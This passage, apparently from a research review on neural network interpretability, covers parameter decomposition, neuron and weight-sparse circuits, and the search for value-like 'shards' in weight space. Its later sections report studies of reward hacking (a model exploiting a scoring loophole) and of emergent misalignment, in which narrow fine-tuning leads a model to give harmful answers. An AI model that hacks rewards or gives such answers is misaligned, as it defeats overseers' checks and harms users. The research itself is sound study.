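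The authors don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible combination of ablations, because in superposition, idle circuits add small errors that mostly cancel. Suppose 100 idle subcomponents affect an output, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01. Their effects cancel when all are present, and random masks typically leave an error of about 0.03. A search that keeps only the positive ones produces an error of 0.5. Requiring robustness to every combination would force the decomposition to mark all 100 as needed, although the network doesn't really use them.

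They instead suggest a practical standard, that the parts should withstand any removals researchers are likely to make. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the same subcomponents for all texts. Those removals are unlikely to match the accidental errors on an unrelated text, and if they did, the model's output would get worse only on that text. The test's search therefore had to use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch.

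This restriction also makes the failures harder to dismiss, because masks that ruin the predictions on 128 texts at once probably exploit more than the accidental errors in one of them. But some of the damage may occur because the search can remove half of a mechanism that consists of several subcomponents, when the requirement should apply only to whole mechanisms. The authors suspect that much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is needed to safely combine explanations of single inputs.

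### Decomposing only what a task uses

Decomposing a model takes far more computation than running it, so trying it on a larger model risks wasting a lot of computation. Decomposing only the parts used for a chosen set of texts takes less. Christensen and Riggs Smith did this with two sentences about athletes, but training on so little text leaves much of each part undetermined. If the only input were (1, 0), for example, a matrix would need the right first column, but its second column could contain anything. Removing such a part could then have unpredictable effects on the model's output for other inputs.

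Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, address this by training on the chosen texts and on general text at the same time. They also give the Δ-component a new purpose. In VPD it should contain nothing useful, but here it holds everything the chosen texts don't need:

- On the chosen texts, the search can remove any fraction of Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it.
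- On general text, Δ always stays in place, and the subcomponents still count towards the importance penalty. A mechanism that only general text needs therefore moves into Δ, where it costs nothing.

In the compressed-computation network, a decomposition targeting three of the 100 inputs recovered the three corresponding mechanisms in about 500 training steps, while a full decomposition took about 2,500.

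They then applied the method to CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model that VPD had decomposed. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL-divergence of about 0.6 from the original model. On every other language they tried, including English and Python, the divergence was at least 2, and the model often repeated a single word.

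The reverse, removing CSS while keeping everything else, is harder because other text uses many of the same subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey selected some subcomponents that were active mainly on CSS, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time damaged the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

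Vigouroux and Sharkey's most precise edits involved two common lines of Python that load libraries, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the token matrices, the method found 248 subcomponents for the first three words of these lines. Some affected only the numpy line and others only the pandas line. Removing these subcomponents erased the completions "np" and "pd" and hardly changed the predictions on general text (a KL-divergence below 0.01). When they trained on the two lines alone, without Δ, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had large side effects.

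They also exchanged the directions written by two matched pairs of subcomponents. In simplified form, the change to each pair was

before: u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

after: u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ

The first subcomponent still reads the signal for numpy, along v₁, but now writes what the pandas subcomponent used to write. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside ordinary programs. Most other predictions barely changed, including predictions of "np" and "pd" in unrelated places.

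This is a stricter test than removal, because training only required that parts be removable and never rewarded them for working after such an exchange. Vigouroux and Sharkey also say they tried only these two pairs. But the lines are short, fixed sequences that the model had memorised, and a fact that people can express in many ways would be harder to isolate.

The parts found this way are also coarser than those from a full decomposition. In the four-layer model, the two import lines needed 77 subcomponents with the targeted method, but the same lines activated at least 1,708 in the full decomposition. The method can merge two parts into one if they are always active together in fixed proportions on the chosen texts, so the choice of texts affects which parts it finds.

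Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to erase knowledge. If either of two mechanisms is enough to do a job, the importance penalty favours keeping only one, and the other can end up in Δ. Full decompositions may have the same problem. To test for it, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed subcomponents both from the complete model and from a circuit containing only the needed parts. If a removal does much less damage in the complete model than in the circuit, there is probably a backup among the parts left out of the circuit.

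They first tried the test on a small network trained to copy a number in either of two attention layers. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts, and the test revealed them. In the language model, they found no such gaps for the numpy and pandas lines, but they saw preliminary signs of some for CSS. The test only works for subcomponents that can be removed with almost no effect on the complete model, so it can't rule out backups elsewhere.

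## Whether the parts found are the network's own

A decomposition can do well on all its training losses even if its parts reflect the method more than the network. Singular value decomposition, for example, returns perpendicular parts from any matrix, even a random one. If VPD's subcomponents are the network's own, a second run from a different random start should find much the same ones, and it should be hard to find a different set that passes the same tests. The subcomponents should also be enough to reconstruct how the network gets from input to output.

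### Running the decomposition twice

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes its four-layer model with different random seeds and compares the results. For each direction in one run, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any direction in the other, then averages these values. It does the same for whole subcomponents, groups of subcomponents and transcoders.

| Objects compared | Average best match |
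|---|---|
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Untrained VPD, directions written or read | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on final predictions (single-layer, cross-layer) | 0.44, 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained on activations (single-layer, cross-layer) | 0.81, 0.61 |

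The untrained rows serve as a baseline, because the best match among many candidates is above zero even by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of this model's residual stream, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, but the best of a thousand random candidates reaches about 0.12. VPD's matches are far above that level, so the two runs find related directions. Still, a similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and one direction then accounts for only a quarter of the other's squared length.

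Whole subcomponents score lower because both of their directions have to match at once:

similarity of two subcomponents = similarity of directions read × similarity of directions written

Two matches of 0.5 multiply to 0.25, close to the measured average of 0.28. That average could come from all the subcomponents matching loosely, or from a minority matching well and the rest hardly at all. At most about 28% of them can have reappeared exactly, since each exact match counts as 1.

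Transcoders were more repeatable than VPD when they were trained to reproduce activations, but not when, like VPD, they were trained to reproduce the network's final predictions. Training on activations involves matching many more numbers, which probably leaves less freedom in what the transcoders learn. But repeatability alone is weak evidence that the parts are the network's own. A list of neurons and a singular value decomposition with no tied singular values are both the same every time, yet neither separated the two mechanisms in the earlier example.

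### Agreement on narrower targets

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their targeted decomposition twice on the same model, using the two Python lines that import numpy and pandas. They paired each subcomponent with the most similar one in the other run and compared their directions. As a baseline, they replaced the second run's subcomponents with untrained ones. The directions that paired subcomponents read from were highly similar, while the directions they wrote to in the query and key matrices were somewhat less similar.

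They also decomposed the model for each line separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, and 32 seemed to serve both lines. The other eight had no strong match. If the method cut up the weights arbitrarily, adding the pandas line could have rearranged all the parts it had found for numpy.

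This is better evidence than the full decomposition provides, but it comes from a much easier case, with two short memorised lines and a few dozen parts. The tests also compare runs of the same method, so any bias the runs share, such as a preference for rank-one parts, would produce agreement whether or not it matched the network's structure. The check isn't independent either, because Sharkey also co-authored the full decomposition.

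### Why two good runs can disagree

Some disagreement between runs is harmless, because a mechanism like the two-by-two identity matrix in SPD's tests has no unique split into rank-one subcomponents. One run might find a subcomponent that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). A second run might use (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one. The closest directions from the two runs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, and the closest subcomponents only 0.5.

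If such mechanisms caused most of the mismatch, comparing whole groups of subcomponents should have raised the scores substantially, but it raised them only from 0.28 to 0.32. The team had not carefully tuned the grouping procedure, so poor groups could also explain the small improvement.

Vigouroux and Sharkey describe another cause, which they call drift. The directions that a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent write can rotate together and still match. The masks should prevent this, because each query subcomponent also has to work with the original key matrix, but the lower agreement in the query and key matrices suggests that some drift remains. Runs can also differ because training stopped before they had settled.

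The worry is that the parts may produce the right outputs through a computation unrelated to the network's. Adversarial masks are also meant to rule this out, but VPD withstands only short searches for them. A similarity score cannot show which of these causes applies.

The paper presenting the full decomposition leaves open how much the scores matter. It suggests that networks may learn well precisely because so many settings of their weights are good solutions, and that there might similarly be many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set. It treats faithfulness to the network's computation as more important than agreement between runs. This is a reasonable reply, but if many sets of parts are equally good, nobody can point to one subcomponent in one run and call it a natural unit of the network.

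### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether an explanation of a network is identifiable, meaning that it is the only one that passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

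Of the circuits tested, 85 still computed XOR without errors when everything outside the circuit was removed. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One reason for such numbers is that a neuron's activations do not determine which values count as "true" and which as "false". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if every value above 0.5 counts as true, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations, but often not all.

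Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate values. They tested each candidate by replacing those neurons' activations with activations from another input and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

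Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Preferring the sparsest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, also have fewer. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

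These results do not apply directly to VPD, whose tests are stricter. Méloux and colleagues accepted a circuit if it worked with everything else removed. The six-subcomponent circuit for "her" passed that kind of test but failed when a search could restore removed parts. VPD's parts also have to add up to the network's weights, and the same set has to work for all inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving in this direction, with criteria that account for all of a network's internal states and justify every omission. The seed comparison indicates that either VPD's criteria still do not determine a unique answer or training does not reliably find it.

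Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to edit a model can likewise accept any decomposition whose edits work. Showing that a network's weights have natural parts takes more than working edits, because several incompatible sets of parts cannot all be the natural one.

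The importance penalty tends to leave out backup mechanisms, which is a problem on either view. If two mechanisms are interchangeable, one run may keep the first and another run the second, with both still reproducing the output. An edit based on either run may then leave the ability intact, because the other mechanism is still there.

### Influence is not computation

A method can also systematically favour the wrong explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy network of logical operations whose true circuit is known, and reports that the transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a shortcut would go straight from Dallas to Austin, leaving out the step through Texas.

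Parameter components have some protection against this, because every combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights and so cannot introduce connections that the architecture lacks. Meeting this condition is not enough to show that the components are the network's own, since the lookup table described earlier also meets it.

Even correct parts would not be a complete explanation. The VPD circuits for "her" and for the closing bracket are attribution graphs, which record how strongly each part influenced later parts on one input. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU neuron, which outputs 3. If the second contribution changes to −4, the contributions sum to −2, but the neuron outputs 0. The graph for the first input records the 2 and the 1 but not the rule for combining them.

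A computational graph would include such rules, so it could calculate the output without the original model. The team acknowledges that it has not produced one. Its attributions come from gradients, which can underestimate influence, as in the earlier example of a near-certain "yes".

To build a computational graph, researchers would have to work out how subcomponents interact at each nonlinearity. In the worst case, the effect of each subcomponent depends on which others are present. Ten subcomponents have 1,024 possible combinations, and 100 have more than 10³⁰.

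The team made a rough estimate of these interactions in the layers of neurons:

interaction of A with B = overlap in the neurons they write to × overlap in their activity

Both overlaps are divided by A's overlap with itself, so A's interaction with itself is 1. If A writes equally to neurons 1 and 2, and B writes with the same strength to neurons 2 and 3, the first overlap is 0.5. If B is as important as A on a fifth of the tokens where A is important, the second overlap is 0.2 and the interaction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

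In the first layer, most interactions had strengths much less than 1. Many of the strong ones were between subcomponents of the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This pattern would make the analysis far easier than the worst case. But the second layer had many more strong interactions, which the team takes as a possible sign that the decomposition went wrong there. The measure of interaction strength also doesn't account for how much an interaction changes the model's output.

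VPD's objective favours using few simple pieces of the weights, which is only a stand-in for performing a simple computation. For example, one rank-one subcomponent can send a single number to a thousand ReLU neurons that switch on at different thresholds, and later weights can combine their outputs into a curve with a thousand bends. The subcomponent counts as one part of its matrix, even though the computation that follows may be very complicated. VPD's developers say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and no reason to think their current substitutes are the best ones.

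### The case for neurons

Decomposing the weights would be unnecessary if ordinary neurons were good enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The team, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, studied a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the model VPD decomposed.

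They first tested whether the model chooses the right verb form, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Their measure was the difference between the scores for the right and wrong forms. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation:

faithfulness = (difference with the circuit − difference with everything averaged) / (difference in the full model − difference with everything averaged)

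If the full model's difference is 5, the circuit's is 4.6, and averaging everything leaves a difference of 1, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The reverse test, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else, checked that the preference disappeared.

Many earlier studies used the output of a whole layer of neurons, after a matrix has mixed their activations into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, where the nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates, and needed circuits only about a hundredth as large. They then used an attribution method that replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the given input. With this method, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no sparser.

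The researchers also traced the question about Dallas. The procedure selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

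This approach is practical because neurons reproduce the network exactly and researchers do not have to train a decomposition first. But Arora and colleagues compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with parameter components. A small circuit for one task also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one job. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. In the earlier two-mechanism example, each input needed only two neurons, but both neurons served both mechanisms.

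Neurons also cover only part of a transformer, because they offer no natural units for attention, where VPD found one operation spread over several heads. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they want better ways to group neurons. A group of neurons that works as a unit is itself a distributed part, which makes the two positions more similar.

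### Training networks with few weights

Another option is to train networks from the start so that their parts line up with single weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained to predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Where they also made activations sparse, they kept only about a quarter of them.

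With so few connections, a model has little room to spread a concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, by searching for the smallest circuit that kept the loss low. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with a similar loss on code.

One model uses nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections in all, so even in this example most of their connections do something else.

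Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Longer text dilutes this average, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted, correctly, that long lists would mislead the model. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

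*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the models' true computations. Even if the circuits are misleading, the individual weights may still be easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights in Gao and colleagues' code model, in a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70M, another ordinary model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in the ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the same procedure could work on ordinary models once researchers find suitable directions in their weight space.

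Gao and colleagues describe sparse training as extremely inefficient and do not expect sparse models to reach the abilities of the leading ones. Making a model sparser improves interpretability but harms its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is easier to interpret and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the inefficiency "terrible" but defends the approach as a straightforward way to guarantee sparse connections without interference weights.

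A sparse model also doesn't show which parts an existing ordinary model uses. As a preliminary answer, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. The training objective rewards matching the ordinary model's predictions even when layers from the two models are mixed. If this worked well, researchers could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, but they would again have to check that a replacement was faithful to the original.

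The circuits traced in these models are also very small. In a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and an attention head.

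## Whether value-like shards correspond to directions in weight space

The parts researchers have found in weights so far link athletes to sports, close brackets and load Python libraries. None of them is a value or a shard in Pope and Turner's sense, which steers behaviour and was shaped by similar past reinforcement. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, a short post by Jacob Drori, proposes a way to look for shards in weight space.

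### Drori's proposal

Drori splits Pope and Turner's definition of a shard into two parts. He represents the computations that certain contexts activate as directions in weight space, such as those that APD, SPD or Local Loss Landscape Decomposition look for. He replaces similar reinforcement events with similar weight updates during reinforcement learning, and uses a sparse autoencoder to decide which updates are similar. He calls these choices somewhat arbitrary, because he mainly wanted a definition he could turn into code.

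A sparse autoencoder has an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D. Given a vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

reconstruction = Dz

Each column of D is a direction of length one, b is a learned offset, and each number in z is the amount of one direction in the reconstruction. Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + α × (sum of the numbers in z)

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input because z is shorter than x. The primer in *Position* (2025) explains that in a sparse autoencoder, z can be longer than x, but only a few of its numbers can be nonzero at once. Suppose many updates are multiples of (1, 1). Rebuilding (2, 2) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes 2 of each, which gives a penalty of 4α, while using the single direction (0.71, 0.71) gives a penalty of 2.83α. The penalty is therefore lower when directions match whole recurring patterns.

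Drori's procedure has four steps:

1. Save the change in the weights at each step of reinforcement learning.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these changes.
3. For each number in z, collect the updates for which it is above zero. These updates form a cluster, and one update can belong to several clusters.
4. Call the corresponding column of D a shard.

Drori expects three difficulties because weight vectors are much longer than activation vectors. The first is storage. The autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) learned from 5 to 50 million activation vectors. Storing five million updates to a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take 10 million gigabytes. Drori suggests studying a small subset of the weights, or training the autoencoder alongside the model and keeping only the latest updates.

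The autoencoder would also be huge, since with 10,000 directions its two matrices would have 20 trillion entries for the same model. The low-rank form in Local Loss Landscape Decomposition would shrink them. It also helps that z need not be longer than x, because Braun and colleagues don't expect a network to have more mechanisms than weights. For activations, z is usually longer.

Finally, updates may not be sums of a few directions. Standard autoencoders rebuild an activation from about 100 directions, and Drori hopes that updates are similar, partly because Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes few weights. That is weak support, since rounding explains most of this sparsity and the finding concerns single weights, not directions. Cai and colleagues provide better support. They report that the leading component of the change in weights develops almost linearly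 during training, and a method built on this regularity sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the final reasoning ability. However, if most updates in a run lie along one line, an autoencoder could rebuild them easily but would find one direction instead of a collection of shards.

There may also be too few updates, since a run produces one per step and may last only a few hundred steps. Each update also averages over many answers, so it blends the reinforcement events that Drori wants to tell apart. Computing a separate gradient for each answer would help with both problems.

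The definition also no longer requires a shard to steer behaviour. Training a model to carry a digit in addition would probably produce similar updates each time, and the resulting direction would count as a shard, so someone would still have to check what each direction does.

### The closest attempt so far

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to carry out Drori's proposal on reinforcement-learning updates. An early forum post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, examined every weight change over full training runs of three-layer language models. The closest recent work is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which decomposed gradients from supervised fine-tuning.

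Rosser used Gemma-3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and restricted training to LoRA matrices with 2.2 million weights in total. The training data were 5,000 instructions with model answers. Rosser computed a gradient for each example, rescaled it so that directions of high curvature would not dominate, and compressed it to 6,800 numbers. Rosser then used a sparse decomposition to rebuild these gradients from 500 shared directions, called atoms.

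To score each atom, Rosser took the 20 examples that used it most and averaged the cosine similarity between their original gradients. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The top 5 corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The atoms grouped examples by the kind of response required, not by subject.

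Some atoms also changed behaviour. Moving the weights along one of them raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to zero. Another atom could make the model reply "Okay" instead of asking for missing input, which it had done in half of the test cases. These figures are the best results from ten settings per atom. The increases are more convincing than the decreases, because a damaged model may also stop writing lists. Large steps along the yes-or-no atom did make the model incoherent.

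None of these atoms looks like a value, but values were unlikely to appear because the training data was full of grammar corrections and arithmetic. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) also trained sparse autoencoders on gradients, but in an image generator. They computed the gradients with respect to a prompt word's vector, which has only 2,048 numbers in their main model. This avoids the size problem, but the resulting directions are not in weight space.

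### When reinforcement learning changes direction

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement-learning updates and a behaviour closer to a value: reward hacking, which means collecting reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In this preliminary study, they trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems with a loophole it could exploit.

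Deng and colleagues compared the directions written by the leading components of each weight matrix's total change after 20 steps and after 80. In a run without hacking, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Under ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily by about step 50, so the two measurements probably fall on either side of the change in behaviour.

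They then tried to prevent the change. A short period of supervised training on clean data gave them a few trusted directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning they replaced each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ gives more weight to the trusted directions that had changed most. Uᵀ measures how much of the gradient would write along each trusted direction, and U converts the result back, so everything else disappears. Without this restriction, the model's true reward, which it can earn only by solving the problems, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With one trusted direction per matrix, it was still 0.514.

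This suggests that the model needed other directions to learn the loophole quickly, but not that hacking has its own direction, because the restriction blocks almost everything outside the clean directions, whether or not it relates to hacking. The restriction also discards most of each gradient, so the model may have learned more slowly for that reason. Repeating the experiment with random directions in place of the clean ones would test this.

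### Activations that track a goal

The best-known evidence for something like a shard comes from activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including shard theory co-founder Alex Turner, studied a network with 3.5 million weights trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

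The network's choice of goal depended on the context. In about 5,000 mazes where the two goals required different turns, a prediction based on three distances was correct 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. This resembles shard theory's example of a person whose inclination towards friendship matters mainly when friends are around.

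About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the decisive turn in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but also something else.

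Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this effect by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to a target square. Averaged over target squares in 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself had a larger effect, which suggests that other parts of the network also encode its location.

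The experiment shows that a trained network can have several goals that depend on context, and that changing a few activations can redirect it. But the channels represent where the cheese is, not how strongly it influences the network's actions. Even after an edit, the mouse sometimes didn't go to the target, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese. Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner must depend at least partly on how the rest of the network uses these channels. Mini and colleagues did not look for the corresponding directions in weight space.

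### Small changes to the weights that produce a trait

Emergent misalignment is a case in which a small change to the weights has a broad effect on behaviour. A model trained on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their co-authors showed in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter is enough. The adapter changes one matrix W so that it computes

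Wx + s(a · x)b

where training chooses the directions a and b and s is a fixed scale. The rest of the model stays as it was. Turner and Soligo's group also reported a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's direction turned abruptly.

Rao and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and alternated between training on the risky answers and the safe ones. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them out of 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

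Training on risky advice caused broad misalignment. Training on just 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse it, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent resistance largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The abrupt turn appeared at about step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases, and it did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour. The adapter does affect behaviour, but its direction may partly encode features of the data unrelated to values.

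Rank-one changes can also bring out desirable behaviour. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that they were enough to safety-train another model with 14 billion weights. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) recovered 73–90% of the gains from full reasoning training by making one rank-one change to each of 448 matrices. They also tried to steer the model along these directions, but the results were inconclusive, and visible effects required more than 50 times the normal activation.

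Some of what a model learns doesn't fit into so few directions. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), LoRA failed to teach models multi-step procedures. In one model, the 128 largest components of each matrix's full update accounted for an average of only 42.5% of the update's squared size. Perhaps a small change is enough when the model already has most of what it needs, but not when it has to learn a new procedure from scratch.

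Weight arithmetic makes no assumption about rank. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced task vectors, which are the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Adding a task vector improves performance on the task, and subtracting it is meant to do the opposite. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, instead compare two models trained on contrasting styles:

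style vector = weights after training on one style − weights after training on its opposite

They then add a chosen amount of this vector to the original model. The subtraction removes what both models learned. Suppose the original weights are (1, 1) and both runs raise the first weight by 0.5 because both train the same answer format. Training on one style raises the second weight by 0.2, and training on the other lowers it by 0.2. The difference is (1.5, 1.2) − (1.5, 0.8) = (0, 0.4), so the change due to the format cancels. The same subtraction could give a vector for honesty or caution, but the vector would also include the effect of any accidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as the length of the answers.

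### Producing a trait and holding it

If adding a direction produces a trait, the original network may still hold that trait somewhere else. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two tests for directions in activation space. Adding the direction should bring out the behaviour, and removing the activations' component along it should suppress the behaviour. The same distinction applies to weights. For a rank-one direction that reads v and writes u, both of length one, the removal is

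W′ = W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ

The number in brackets measures how much of the direction the original matrix contains, and it can be zero even if adding the direction has a large effect.

Suppose a neuron helps a model write fictional villains. It computes ReLU(x − 5), where x measures how strongly the text calls for a villain, and a higher output makes the model's wording more malicious. A second input, y, is 1 when a user asks for advice and 0 otherwise, but its weight is 0. When a user asks for advice and x = 0, the neuron therefore outputs 0. If an adapter raises the weight of y from 0 to 7, the neuron instead outputs 0 + 7 − 5 = 2, and the model gives malicious advice.

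The adapter has connected advice to a mechanism the model already had. Removing the adapter's direction from the original model would do nothing, because the original weight was zero. The ability to write maliciously depends on other weights, and many other changes could have activated it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that fits this picture. They could predict how aligned a model's answers to the test questions would be after narrow training by using its activations on the same questions before that training. The harmful behaviour seems to follow distinctions the model had already learned, although successful prediction doesn't prove that the same mechanisms produce both.

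Adding a direction can also fail to reveal a trait that the network already has. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compared two open-weight models and called a trait natural if it was part of their default behaviour. All nine traits related to acting as an agent were natural in both models, while all ten undesirable traits were steerable. If a model already scores at the top of a test for dependability, adding a "dependable" direction changes the result little. Experiments that add directions are therefore best at finding traits a model doesn't normally show, whereas the question about shards mostly concerns traits it does show.

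*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells in which directions for personality traits detected those traits well but were less effective for steering.

### Values that no single part contains

Sceptics can accept all these experiments and still deny that a value is a direction in weight space. One reason is that a value may exist only in how several mechanisms interact. Suppose a model avoids misleading people by predicting what a reader will believe and comparing that with what is true. Suppose it also uses the first mechanism to write stories and the second to check for errors. Removing either mechanism would make the model less honest but would also damage its other abilities, so neither is specific to honesty.

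Shard theory gives interaction a large role. In LawrenceC's account of it, shards influence actions indirectly, by making bids to a planner. A baby's juice shard may bring up a memory of drinking juice because doing so has led to plans that ended with juice. Removing the planner would disable this shard and all the others.

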